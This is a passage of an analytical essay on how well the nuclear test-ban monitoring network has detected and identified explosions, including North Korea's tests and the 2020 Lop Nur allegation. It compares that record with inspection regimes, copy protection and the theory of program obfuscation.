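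The number of certified stations rose from three in October 2000 to 264 in February 2011 and 293 at the end of 2025. With 14 certified laboratories, that made 307 of the planned 337 facilities, the same total CTBTO (2026) gave in February 2026. The rising count somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because certification is the last step in setting up a station and many stations were recording earthquakes before they were certified. By mid-2000, Sykes judged that the seismic stations were meeting the magnitude 4 goal everywhere except a few isolated parts of the southern oceans.

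Construction has taken much longer than experts expected. In *Progress in CTBT Monitoring Since its 1999 Senate Defeat*, Hafemeister (2007) thought the network might be 90% complete in 2010. In February 2013 only 81% of the facilities were certified, and thirteen years later the share was just 91%. At the end of 2025, work had not started on 13 stations.

Certification also doesn't guarantee that a station is working. All 11 hydroacoustic stations counted as certified at the end of 2025, yet half of one had been out of service for 12 years. Engineers restored it in 2026, and CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* reported full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time. More than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support in 2025, and CTBTO warns that it can't keep running equipment past its useful life.

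Supporters of the treaty were plainly wrong in forecasting that nobody would build the network if the Senate refused to ratify. In *International Monitoring System as a Nuclear Test Verification Tool*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Spring and Dodge (2013) pointed out that 314 facilities already existed or were under construction although the treaty was not in force.

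### Six tests in North Korea

North Korea is the only country known to have tested nuclear weapons this century. The network detected all six of its tests:

| Date | Magnitude (mb) | Estimated yield in kilotons | IMS stations that detected it | Area of uncertainty in square kilometres | Radioactive gas confirmed by the network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 22 | About 880 | Yes, after two weeks |
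| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 7.7 ± 2.0 | 61 | 265 | No |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 13.5 ± 4.1 | 96 | 181 | Yes, after about 55 days |
| 6 January 2016 | About 4.9 | 11.4 ± 4.4 | 27 (early count) | – | No |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 18.0 ± 5.9 | 25 (first automatic analysis) | – | No |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 109 ± 49 | More than 100 | 109 | No |

The yields are Yao and colleagues' 2018 estimates, as listed in *North Korea Nuclear Tests*. For the first three tests, the station counts come from the CTBTO and the areas from the Arms Control Association. The September 2016 count, from CTBTO's *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test*, covers only the stations that contributed to the first computer analysis, and the January 2016 count, reported by E-International Relations, appears to be similarly early. These two low counts therefore do not mean that the network had become worse.

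The 2006 test is the best evidence for the scientists' forecast. It was smaller than the one kiloton they had promised to detect, and CTBTO's *Fact Sheet* says the network had only 180 stations at the time, just over half the planned number. The test also took place in East Asia, where a 2005 performance test had found that the incomplete primary network fell short of its final goal by 0.3 of a magnitude unit, according to Hafemeister. Even so, the network located the test accurately enough for an inspection under the treaty.

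The network located tests more precisely as more stations came into use. Member states received data on North Korea's 2013 test before the country announced it, and infrasound stations detected a North Korean test for the first time. The 2017 explosion was so large that underwater microphones at four hydroacoustic stations picked it up. Zampolli, Nielsen and colleagues believe no nuclear test had registered on those instruments before.

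Telling the explosions from earthquakes was harder. The Vienna centre sets aside events that look like earthquakes, partly by comparing their surface waves with their body waves. The tests of 2006 and 2009 came close to being set aside on that comparison, so the organisation adopted a stricter rule for excluding events in 2010. Seismologists could see much more clearly that the 2006 test was an explosion when they compared its P-waves and S-waves at high frequencies. Member states would still have had the recordings if the screening had gone wrong, but the episode shows that detecting a small test does not ensure that everyone will recognise it as an explosion.

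Yield was the hardest to measure. The usual formula for this kind of rock gives about 1.2 kilotons for the 2009 test, which had a magnitude of 4.52, while Yao and colleagues estimated 7.7 kilotons and American intelligence said only "a few" kilotons. Depth probably explains much of the difference, since the formula assumes a normal burial depth. Under American practice as Sykes describes it, a 7.7-kiloton bomb would be buried about 240 metres deep. Yao and colleagues estimated that this one was 690 metres deep, where it would produce weaker seismic waves.

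For the 2017 test, CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* records that analysts raised the magnitude from 5.8 to 6.1. That looks like a small correction, but with a multiplier of 0.75 it makes the yield about 2.5 times larger:

10^(0.3 / 0.75) = 10^0.4 ≈ 2.5

The Norwegian observatory NORSAR first estimated the yield at 120 kilotons, in *Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017*. A few days later the CTBTO gave a range of 100 to 600 kilotons, as NPR (2017) reported. The scientific societies had not promised accurate yields in 1999, so the wide range does not count against their forecast. But it would have frustrated a government that wanted to know whether North Korea had built a hydrogen bomb.

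### Proof that an explosion was nuclear

The network obtained proof from radioactive gas in only two of the six cases. A station at Yellowknife in Canada detected xenon after the 2006 test. After the 2013 test, stations at Takasaki in Japan and Ussuriysk in Russia took nearly eight weeks to detect it, according to the CTBTO.

North Korea's 2009 test is the most troubling case. It was much larger than the 2006 test, and the network had more than twice as many gas detectors by then, but none found anything that analysts could link to the test. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* cites an estimate that North Korea had contained more than 99.9% of the radioactive material. American intelligence therefore said the explosion was "probably" nuclear.

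Geoffrey Forden, a scientist at MIT, considered whether North Korea could have faked the test with ordinary explosives. He calculated that four ten-ton truckloads a day would fill a chamber with 2,500 tons of TNT in about two months, and thought that other countries might not notice. The seismologist Paul Richards replied that this was technically possible but highly implausible. The explosives would all have had to go off at the same instant, and he did not believe that North Korea could have prepared them unobserved. Few people now doubt that the test was nuclear, but that conclusion relies on the test's context as well as on the network's data.

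The National Research Council estimated in 2012 that at least half of underground tests near one kiloton or larger might release enough xenon for equipment like the network's to detect off-site. Two detections in six tests is slightly below that rate, but six tests are too few to refute the estimate, which also did not account for wind carrying the gas away from the nearest stations.

### Why do the published thresholds differ?

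Experts have given several figures for the smallest underground explosion that the network can detect:

| Source | Yield in kilotons | Area | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific societies, 1999 | About 1 | Whole world | A complete network |
| National Academy of Sciences, 2002 | 0.1 | Europe, Asia, North America and North Africa | A complete network that can also identify the event as an explosion |
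| National Academy of Sciences, 2002 | 0.01 or less | Some places, such as the Russian test site on Novaya Zemlya | The same |
| National Research Council, 2012 | 0.09 to 0.22 | Europe, Asia and North Africa | Detection only, by the 38 primary stations sending data in late 2007 |
| National Research Council, 2012 | 0.22 to 0.56 | Whole world | The same |
| CTBTO, 2026 | About 0.5 | No area given | Not stated |

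The Council found that the network would detect a seismic event of magnitude 3.8 anywhere in the world with 90% probability. For a tamped explosion, that magnitude corresponds to 0.22 kilotons in rock like Kazakhstan's, which is also found in North Korea and most of Russia, and to 0.56 kilotons in rock like Nevada's, which is also found in Iran and much of Turkey.

Detection also depends on how far stations are from the explosion. Stations within about 1,600 km can use its high-frequency waves, but these pass through the most varied part of the Earth, so seismologists must first study how each region distorts them. Europe and Asia have many well-studied stations, while the southern oceans have few. The threshold for Europe, Asia and North Africa is therefore magnitude 3.4, equivalent to an explosion 2.5 times smaller than one of magnitude 3.8.

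The CTBTO's current figure of about 500 tonnes is larger than most of the figures from 2012, even though the network has grown since. It is close to the 0.56 kilotons that the Council gave for the least favourable rock anywhere in the world, so it is probably a cautious statement of what the network can guarantee almost everywhere, not a sign that its instruments have become less sensitive.

The threshold also depends on what the network has to do. The Council counts an event as detected when three stations record it, which is enough to locate it. Identifying its cause traditionally required a stronger signal. With good stations nearby, seismologists can now sometimes identify an explosion from one or two recordings, but in the Middle East the rock weakens S-waves so much that identification remains harder than detection. Proving that a small explosion was nuclear requires radioactive material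 from it. For tests of less than a few kilotons, this might require a site inspection, according to the 2002 study.

The network can detect a ten-ton explosion in any ocean, and one of less than a ton in most of them, because sound travels well through deep water. In 2012 its infrasound stations could detect a one-kiloton explosion in the air over about 80% of the Earth's surface. Radionuclide stations are more sensitive to explosions in the air, but they can't detect one until the wind carries radioactive material to them.

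The Council's thresholds are the sizes at which an explosion has a 90% chance of being detected, and a somewhat smaller explosion might still have an even chance. A country that wanted to cheat would need much better odds of escaping detection, so it would have to stay well below the published threshold. It would also have to consider instruments outside the network. The Council estimated that nearby stations of all kinds could detect explosions of about 20 tons in countries that concern the United States, which also has its own classified sensors.

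### Was North Korea an easy trial?

Spring and Dodge called the network useful but insufficient. They argued that it could not detect very small tests or tests that a state tried to conceal, so it could not verify a treaty that bans every nuclear explosion. On this view, the North Korean record proves little about whether the network could detect a hidden test. North Korea announced each of its six tests, made no known attempt to muffle one, and carried them all out in rock that transmits seismic waves well.

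This objection is largely correct about concealment. The record is also biased, because it would not include a test that every instrument missed. But the trial was harder than the objection suggests. The stations did not need an announcement to record the waves, and the first test was smaller than the network was designed to detect, when the network was little more than half built. North Korea also contained the gas from most of its tests, whether deliberately or not, and this did not prevent detection.

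Lott's claim about a 70-kiloton test is much weaker. He assumed that the network could not detect one kiloton, and the 2006 test proved that it could. His example fails even if the muffling works perfectly. In rock like Kazakhstan's, the usual formula gives:

- Tamped: 4.45 + 0.75 × log 70 = 5.83
- Muffled by a factor of 70: 5.83 − 1.85 = 3.98

In rock like Nevada's, the magnitude would be about 3.6. Both figures are above 3.4, the magnitude the network can detect across Europe and Asia, where all three countries Helms named are. Analysts would still have to distinguish the event from many small earthquakes, but Lott had said the network would not detect it at all.

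The country would also need a very large cavity, because the volume required increases in proportion to the yield. The cavity calculated for five kilotons is 86 metres across, so a 70-kiloton test at the same depth would need a sphere more than 200 metres across. Sykes was right to call the claims about 60 and 70 kilotons "hugely exaggerated".

The main forecasts have fared as follows:

| Forecast | Verdict | Reason |
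|---|---|---|
| The network will detect events of about magnitude 4, or one kiloton (scientific societies, 1999) | Held | It detected a smaller test in 2006 |
| It will locate them within 1,000 square kilometres (the same) | Held | The published areas for North Korea's tests range from 109 to about 880 |
| A muffled test of 60 or 70 kilotons would escape detection (Helms and Lott, 1999) | Failed | Its signal would exceed the threshold in the countries named |
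| North Korea could carry out significant tests undetected (Helms, 1999) | Failed for open tests, never tested for muffled ones | The network detected all six |
| China and Russia could do the same (Helms, 1999) | Never tested | Neither is known to have tried a test of significant size |
| The network can detect and identify 0.1 kilotons across most of the northern continents (National Academy of Sciences, 2002) | Never tested | The smallest confirmed test was about 0.5 kilotons |
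| Nobody can confidently hide a fully muffled test of more than one or two kilotons (the same) | Never tested | Nobody is known to have tried since the network began |

The 0.1-kiloton estimate has better support than the other untested claims, because seismologists can check the network's sensitivity against thousands of small earthquakes and ordinary explosions. They have only the few old experiments in cavities to check claims about muffled tests.

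On-site inspection has not had a real trial either. It could supply the proof of a nuclear explosion that gas detectors often miss, but inspectors may go in only after the treaty enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications. Spring and Dodge worry that a violator would then delay the vote on an inspection until the gases had decayed. Approval takes 30 of the 51 votes on the treaty's executive council, not the two-thirds majority they claim, but a determined country might still delay the vote that long.

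The organisation can only rehearse inspections. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a mock inspection in Namibia, the organisation's first full-scale exercise since 2014. Its head, Robert Floyd, explained in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) that the planners hid evidence of an imaginary test in the landscape. One team searched for it while another played the suspected country.

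## Why can the network not settle disputes over very small explosions?

The CTBT bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but does not define the term. The United States applies a zero-yield standard, under which an experiment breaks the ban if it starts a self-sustaining (supercritical) chain reaction, no matter how little energy it releases. Subcritical experiments, in which ordinary explosives compress plutonium without starting such a reaction, remain legal. *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, counts 34 American subcritical experiments since 1992.

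Experts disagree about whether other countries accept the same boundary. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, writes that all the negotiating governments understood the treaty to ban all supercritical reactions. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, say that no agreed definition exists and that the boundary is technically hard to draw.

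Under the American standard, the legal limit is far below anything the network can identify. SWP equates the nuclear energy from a subcritical experiment with about 0.1 milligrams of TNT, while the CTBTO puts the network's threshold at about 500 tonnes. A chain reaction equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT would break the ban, but from a distance it would look like the ordinary explosives that started it. Satellites don't help much either because, as Sykes points out, subcritical experiments take place underground and use much of the same equipment as real tests.

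### Two suspicions about Russia

On 14 August 1997 Russia carried out a subcritical experiment at its test site on Novaya Zemlya, a group of islands in the Arctic. Two days later seismometers recorded a small event in the region. According to Sykes, the US government first located it using only two stations, both in southern Scandinavia, and somebody entered the position of an old nuclear test as that of the new event. On 18 August the CIA issued an urgent alert that Russia had probably tested a bomb. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to complain.

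Within hours, the monitoring network's data centre had placed the event well offshore in the Kara Sea. Over the next few weeks, seismologists in the United States, Norway, France and Britain identified it as a small earthquake. In November the CIA accepted that the event was almost certainly unconnected with the test site and was not nuclear, but said experts could not tell whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. Sykes thought they could tell, because a chemical explosion in the sea would have produced a large peak in the spectrum of the seismic waves, and the recordings showed none.

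The event's location was the main reason Russia was cleared. The same signal from directly beneath the test site would have been much harder to dismiss. If the event had been a tamped explosion, its yield would have been only about 50 tons, a tenth of the network's present threshold.

The second suspicion became public in October 1999, just before the Senate debated the treaty. The *Washington Post* reported that Russia might have carried out two nuclear explosions on Novaya Zemlya in September, and that the CIA did not have enough data to identify them. The *Washington Times* gave the dates as 8 and 23 September.

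Norwegian seismologists continuously calculate the smallest event at the site that their stations would probably detect. On 23 September the figure was mb 1.84, and they detected nothing. Sykes concluded that any tamped explosion that day must have been smaller than about one ton, and that an explosion in a large, deep cavity in hard rock was unlikely to have exceeded 15 tons. He gave no separate figure for 8 September, saying only that the limits were somewhat higher at other times.

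A lack of signals can therefore set an upper limit on a test's yield but cannot show that the yield was zero. It could not rule out a half-ton Russian explosion on 23 September.

### The signal from Lop Nur

In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, Thomas DiNanno (2026), the US State Department's under secretary for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. He also said that China was preparing for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons".

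The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, replied the same day that the network had not detected any event on the date in question "consistent with the characteristics" of a nuclear test. He said more detailed analysis had not changed that finding.

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, presented the American evidence. A station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from China's test site at Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 UTC. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. Six days later he used the weaker phrase "probable explosion", according to Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He based this on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, and said the signal was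 not typical of mining.

In a second statement, also on 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) said the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at the time in question. Both were far below 500 tonnes, so Floyd said nobody could confidently assess their cause from this data alone.

Rodgers and Bermudez quoted the first of the two statements to support their conclusion that they had found no sign of a test. The second is hard to use that way, because an event of unknown cause might have been a test. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why Floyd mentioned the two events only after eleven days. One possible reason is that DiNanno had named only a date, while Yeaw gave the exact time.

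The Norwegian observatory NORSAR also found a signal. Its P-waves were strong compared with its S-waves, which fits an explosion. But according to Liang, NORSAR warned that earthquakes can show the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

It is also unclear how the second event fits the American account of a single explosion. SWP suggests that it was a cavity collapsing after the blast. This can happen, but a cavity collapses where the explosion took place, and the positions the CTBTO published for the two events are about 60 km apart. Osugi adds that both positions are more than 100 km from the test site. Signals this weak give poor locations, so the published positions may be wrong, in which case they are also poor evidence that anything happened at Lop Nur.

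China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. It did not comment on the seismic events, according to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira's *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026). The seismologist Paul Richards told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have data from closer stations, which could settle the matter (*Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*, 2026). The United States may also be holding back evidence, such as intercepted conversations or radioactive material collected by aircraft. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether he had anything beyond the seismic readings.

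Researchers outside government have not found much more. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area at Lop Nur from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They called this inconclusive because China could have used another part of the site or left nothing visible from above. They also searched several public databases and found no event at the site.

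The databases are weaker evidence than they appear, because they can miss many small events in the region. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026), the seismologist Ivan Kitov estimates that the Vienna centre's reviewed catalogue for the region is complete only down to about mb 4.0. He searched the network's recordings from 21 to 23 June again, looking for weaker signals with the same shape as those from 76 known events. His program found 30 events in three days, 12 of them on 22 June, while the reviewed catalogue had only one. Twenty of the 30 fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggested to him that most came from mining and other industry. Analysts have not checked these automatic results, and Kitov did not know the exact time of the alleged test, so he did not single out any event as the suspect.

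In August 2026 SWP still considered the evidence inconclusive, although it thought Germany should take the allegation seriously. On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives with radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). The results may help analysts reinterpret old recordings, but they cannot provide the missing recordings from stations closer to Lop Nur.

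### How large could the explosion have been?

Suppose that the event was a nuclear test. The National Research Council's formula for Lop Nur, with the multiplier of 1.0 that it uses for small events, gives the yield of a tamped explosion:

log Y = 2.75 − 4.45 = −1.70, so Y ≈ 0.02 kilotons, or 20 tons

Other estimates are lower. Osugi gives NORSAR's range as 3 to 15 tonnes, and SWP says that the State Department estimated 10 tons. If China muffled the explosion, the true yield was larger by about the same factor as the reduction in the signal:

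| Where the bomb was | Reduction in signal | Yield if the signal looks like 3 tons | If it looks like 10 tons | If it looks like 20 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packed tightly in rock | None | 3 tons | 10 tons | 20 tons |
| In a tunnel-shaped cavity | 5 to 10 times | 15 to 30 tons | 50 to 100 tons | 100 to 200 tons |
| In a large cavity in rock | 20 to 40 times | 60 to 120 tons | 200 to 400 tons | 400 to 800 tons |
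| In a large cavity in salt | 70 times | 210 tons | 700 tons | 1,400 tons |

The same signal fits yields from 3 to 1,400 tons, a nearly 500-fold range. The figures for tunnels come from Kitov, who cites experiments with chemical explosives, and those for large cavities come from the National Research Council's 2012 study, as Liang reports them.

The case in the bottom row is the least likely. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur suitable for decoupling because it lies on a salt lake, but Liang notes that China carried out its known tests there in granite and other rock. Sykes also wrote that western China is too dry to hollow out large salt cavities with water.

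SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons would strongly suggest a nuclear explosion, since legal weapons experiments are less powerful. This argument is circular, because the yield is that high only if China hid the explosion in a cavity, which is part of what the United States has to prove. Christopher Wright, an independent analyst, told Science that without a cavity, a few tons of chemical explosive could have produced the signal.

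### Why can't inspectors go and look?

The treaty's negotiators expected disputes like this one. Floyd told diplomats that the network "was never meant to stand alone" (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2026). The treaty also provides for consultations between governments, voluntary confidence-building measures and on-site inspections. Under the voluntary measures, for example, China could announce large chemical explosions in advance, with the threshold for notice at 300 tonnes of TNT, according to Osugi.

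Inspectors would look for radioactive gas and underground damage. According to *Science*, they could find a hidden cavity by measuring small changes in gravity and in how well the ground conducts electricity, or by sending vibrations through the rock.

None of this is available until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 listed countries with nuclear capabilities. Nine of them have not ratified it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not. Russia had ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. In 2025 the American delegation told the United Nations that the United States was not pursuing ratification. The country making the accusation and the country denying it are therefore both preventing the inspection that might settle their dispute.

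Even if the treaty were in force, this case would be difficult to settle by inspection. Inspectors may search up to 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a square about 32 km on each side. The CTBTO's two published positions are almost twice that far apart, and neither is at the test site, so the United States would need other information to choose where to send the inspectors. Any radioactive gas would have decayed long ago, although a large cavity might still be there.

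Governments could also agree to visits without the treaty. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to its test site in Nevada, but SWP reports that China and Russia declined.

### Do explosions this small matter?

The physicist Richard Garwin told the Senate in 1999 that a country might secretly test somewhere between zero and 10 kilotons, but that scientists had studied the military value of such tests thoroughly and found it minimal. A country developing a hydrogen bomb would need a test of more than about 10 kilotons to have much confidence in it, and a simple bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima needs no test at all. Sykes added that only about 5% of American tests between 1980 and 1984 were below one kiloton, which suggests that the weapons laboratories did not give small tests a high priority. He thought Russia could learn nothing from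 a test of 1 to 15 tons that it could not learn from a legal subcritical experiment.

Paul Robinson, director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, took the opposite view at the same hearings. He said the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it kept strictly to zero yield while others tested up to the limit of detection. American officials were still making this argument in 2026, as the Morung Express reported in *US accuses China of yield-producing nuclear test, warns of 'intolerable disadvantage'*.

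The National Research Council's 2012 study partly supports both men. In Liang's summary, tests below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 tons and one kiloton could help a country improve its designs and try out compact warheads. China probably learned little about new weapons from the 2020 event if it was a tamped test of 10 or 20 tons, but it could have been useful if it was a muffled test of 400 tons.

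The benefit also depends on which country is testing. Garwin was mainly concerned with what it takes to develop a new type of weapon, but China has had hydrogen bombs for decades and may want data to check its computer models. It has announced only 45 tests, while the United States has carried out more than 1,000, so each extra result is worth more to China. For the same reason, SWP argues that the United States would lose out if all the major powers resumed testing.

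A banned explosion need not be part of a weapons programme. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that China may have had an accident during a safety test, in which engineers check that a warhead will not produce a nuclear explosion if its ordinary explosives go off by mistake. Coulomb-C, an American safety test in 1957, unexpectedly produced a 500-ton explosion.

If the American government insists on testing, Rodgers and Bermudez would prefer an agreement that permits very small explosions, perhaps below 500 tons, under open monitoring. This would bring the legal limit closer to the smallest explosion the network can identify. But it would legalise some of the tests that the National Research Council considered useful for designing compact warheads. A country could also still try to pass off a larger, muffled explosion as a permitted one.

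## Why was detecting explosions easier than restricting computers?

The test ban's monitors have done most of what their supporters promised for open explosions, while Clipper's access mechanism and most copy protection failed. At least four differences could explain this. Explosions leave traces that nobody can take back, the sensors are beyond the tester's control, a monitoring network becomes less effective only gradually, and it needs only a fair chance of catching a violation. All four fit the three disputes equally well, so we cannot tell from these disputes alone which one matters. Other cases can help, especially pairs that differ in only one important way.

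### Traces

A one-kiloton explosion releases about four trillion joules in a fraction of a second. According to the National Research Council, a bomb in the air produces a flash, a radio pulse, low-frequency sound and radioactive debris. Testing underground hides the flash and can contain the debris, but the surrounding rock carries seismic waves around the world. By contrast, copying a film at home produces no signal that anyone far away could detect.

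But computers do leave traces that investigators have often used. In 2011 Blaze looked at the latest official figures on American wiretaps, which showed that police had encountered encryption in six of 3,194 cases and that it had never kept them from the evidence. He explained that data encrypted in transit is nearly always stored unencrypted on some computer that the police can get into. Those figures predate phones and messaging apps that encrypt everything by default, so they are a poor guide to the present, but they show that digital activity is not inherently hidden.

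Some physical activity is also very hard to recognise. Whitehair and Brugger explain in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 outlaws germ weapons but contains no verification measures. Governments began negotiating an addition to the treaty in 1995, and the United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (International Information Programs, 2001) prints the speech in which the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, explained why.

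Mahley compared biological weapons with chemical ones, which another treaty already covered. For economic reasons, only a limited number of plants make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and they need recognisable equipment because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive. Countries can declare them all, inspectors can visit each one regularly, and an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. But a government could convert almost any sizeable biological facility to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced useful, accurate or complete information.

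His government had a stake in the outcome, since it had the largest biodefence programme any participant had described and its companies had trade secrets to protect. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, other countries considered the draft flawed but reasonably balanced. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argued that the talks would have deadlocked even without the American rejection. The inspections were never tried, so nobody knows how well they would have worked.

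Even so, the contrast with chemical weapons is useful because the proposed methods were much the same. If Mahley was right, the difference was how easily an inspector could tell a weapons plant from a lawful one. Monitors need a trace that lawful activity rarely produces. A large nuclear test leaves one, but the seismic waves from a very small test can look like those from a mining blast or a minor earthquake.

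### Control over the sensors

Iraq's nuclear programme shows the risk of inspecting only what a country declares. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a system of inspections, called safeguards, to check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Before 1991 it verified only declared materials and installations. Baute (2004), who directed the agency's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline Iraq* that this let Iraq run a secret weapons programme undetected for a decade. Much of the work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear research centre.

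In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the inspectors far wider powers. By that summer, surprise visits had forced Iraq to admit to parts of the programme. Inspectors also wiped surfaces and analysed the particles, a technique that became one of the agency's most effective. By Baute's account, they had broadly uncovered the programme well before August 1995, when a senior official's defection led Iraq to hand over many more documents.

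Iraq's programme had been leaving physical traces, but inspectors were confined to declared sites and did not see them. Their access widened in 1991, though other things also changed that year, because Iraq had just lost a war and foreign governments began to share intelligence. Still, it seems very unlikely that a programme hidden for a decade would have been exposed so quickly if inspectors had remained confined to declared sites.

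Inspectors' access also mattered later in Iraq. None worked there between the end of 1998 and November 2002, and Baute found satellite images far from sufficient to establish whether nuclear work was going on. After inspectors returned, they carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites. On 7 March 2003 the agency reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and the American-led search after the invasion found nothing to contradict this.

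The test ban's monitoring network depends partly on the countries it monitors. Host countries support its 120 auxiliary seismic stations, for example. But if a country interfered with its own station, its neighbours' stations could still detect a test. The National Research Council counts thousands more stations that belong to neither the treaty network nor the American government's own system. Sensors can therefore be located in a suspected country, provided that country does not control all the sensors needed to detect a test.

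The Xbox 360 shows the same difference within a single product. Microsoft's servers could still detect many modified consoles after their owners had defeated the checks inside them. Clipper checked the LEAF inside the user's equipment, and the police took no part in the call.

The Xbox One does not fit this explanation well. Its consoles were in customers' homes for more than twelve years before anyone publicly broke their protection. A check in the attacker's hands can therefore last for the product's useful life, although designers have seldom achieved this.

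### Does theory prove that restriction must fail?

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a single machine that could do the work of any other computing machine, given a description of it. Modern computers have this property, called universality, apart from the limits of their memory. Doctorow (2011), a writer and critic of DRM, built an argument on it in *The Coming War on General Computation*. He pointed out that a car without a hands-free phone is still a car, but that nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the ones somebody dislikes. The nearest substitute is a complete computer with added software that monitors its owner.

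Such software cannot recognise every forbidden program. Suppose somebody wrote a perfect checker that could examine any program and report whether it would ever copy a film. Take any program P, and write a new program that does two things:

1. It runs P in isolation, so that P cannot copy anything itself.
2. If P finishes, it copies a film.

The new program copies a film only if P finishes. The checker would therefore reveal whether P finishes, and Turing proved that no method can do this for every program. Rice's theorem extends this result to almost any question about what a program computes.

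Manufacturers can avoid having to recognise bad programs by building devices that refuse any program without their digital signature, which is how game consoles work. Doctorow mentions signatures himself, and objects mainly that they let outsiders control a machine against its owner's wishes. Universality therefore does not prove that restriction must fail, but it does explain why one lapse can be so damaging, because an attacker who gets a single program of his own running with full privileges can then run any other.

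Signatures do not keep a secret, such as a decryption key, hidden inside software that an attacker can read. For that, companies use obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it does the same job but nobody can understand it. Ideally, someone holding the rewritten program could learn nothing more from it than they could by feeding in inputs and reading the outputs. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012) proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a 2001 paper, that no method can achieve this for every program.

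The basic idea needs two programs that share two long secret numbers, a and b:

- C(x) = b if x = a, and 0 otherwise
- D(P) = 1 if P(a) = b, and 0 otherwise

D takes another program as its input. Someone who can run C and D but doesn't have their code can try values of x, but if a has 80 bits, each guess has one chance in 2^80 of being right, so C looks to him like a program that always outputs 0. He cannot learn more from D, because he has no program that turns a into b to give it.

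An attacker who holds the code of C, however scrambled, does have a program that turns a into b. He gives it to D, which runs it on a, gets b and outputs 1, so he learns that C does not always output 0. Better scrambling cannot prevent this, because the scrambled program must still turn a into b. Barak and colleagues combined C and D into one program and strengthened the result, so that the attacker recovers the entire original code. The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time, and a version of it holds if the scrambled program occasionally gives wrong answers.

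They called their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and a DVD player has no obvious need for anything like D. They also wrote that some weaker method could still be useful for protecting software. But avoiding complicated programs would not help much, because any class of programs too simple to include their counterexample would also leave out many programs that cryptographers need.

Cryptographers have since made progress on a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that nobody can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that are the same size and always give the same outputs. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to do this for programs in general, given four assumptions that cryptographers had long studied for other purposes. Earlier methods relied on new assumptions, several of which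 other researchers later broke. The new method hides a secret in a program as well as any rewriting of similar size could, but that may not be enough if every version reveals the secret.

*The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) proves that if the weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, can be achieved for all programs, then ideal obfuscation is impossible for many ordinary ones, including encryption programs that generate their own random choices in the usual way. The proof assumes that the attacker has some extra information about the type of program, but not about the particular one he is attacking. The result weakens the objection that only contrived programs are impossible to protect.

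None of this is practical yet. *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025) lists several components that nobody had implemented efficiently. In June 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said that a secure and usable version remained out of reach, according to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography*. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), however, predicts that the extra computation will be tolerable for its own purpose. Even perfect obfuscation would not stop people from copying films, because the player has to show the picture and the player's owner can record it.

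The theory is therefore a good reason to doubt any promise to hide a key in software for ever. It applies much less to tamper-resistant hardware, where the attacker cannot simply read the whole program. It also does not explain most of the famous failures. For example, the designers of HDCP made the avoidable mistake of using equations that anyone with enough device keys could solve, and Sony made another by repeating a number that should have been random.

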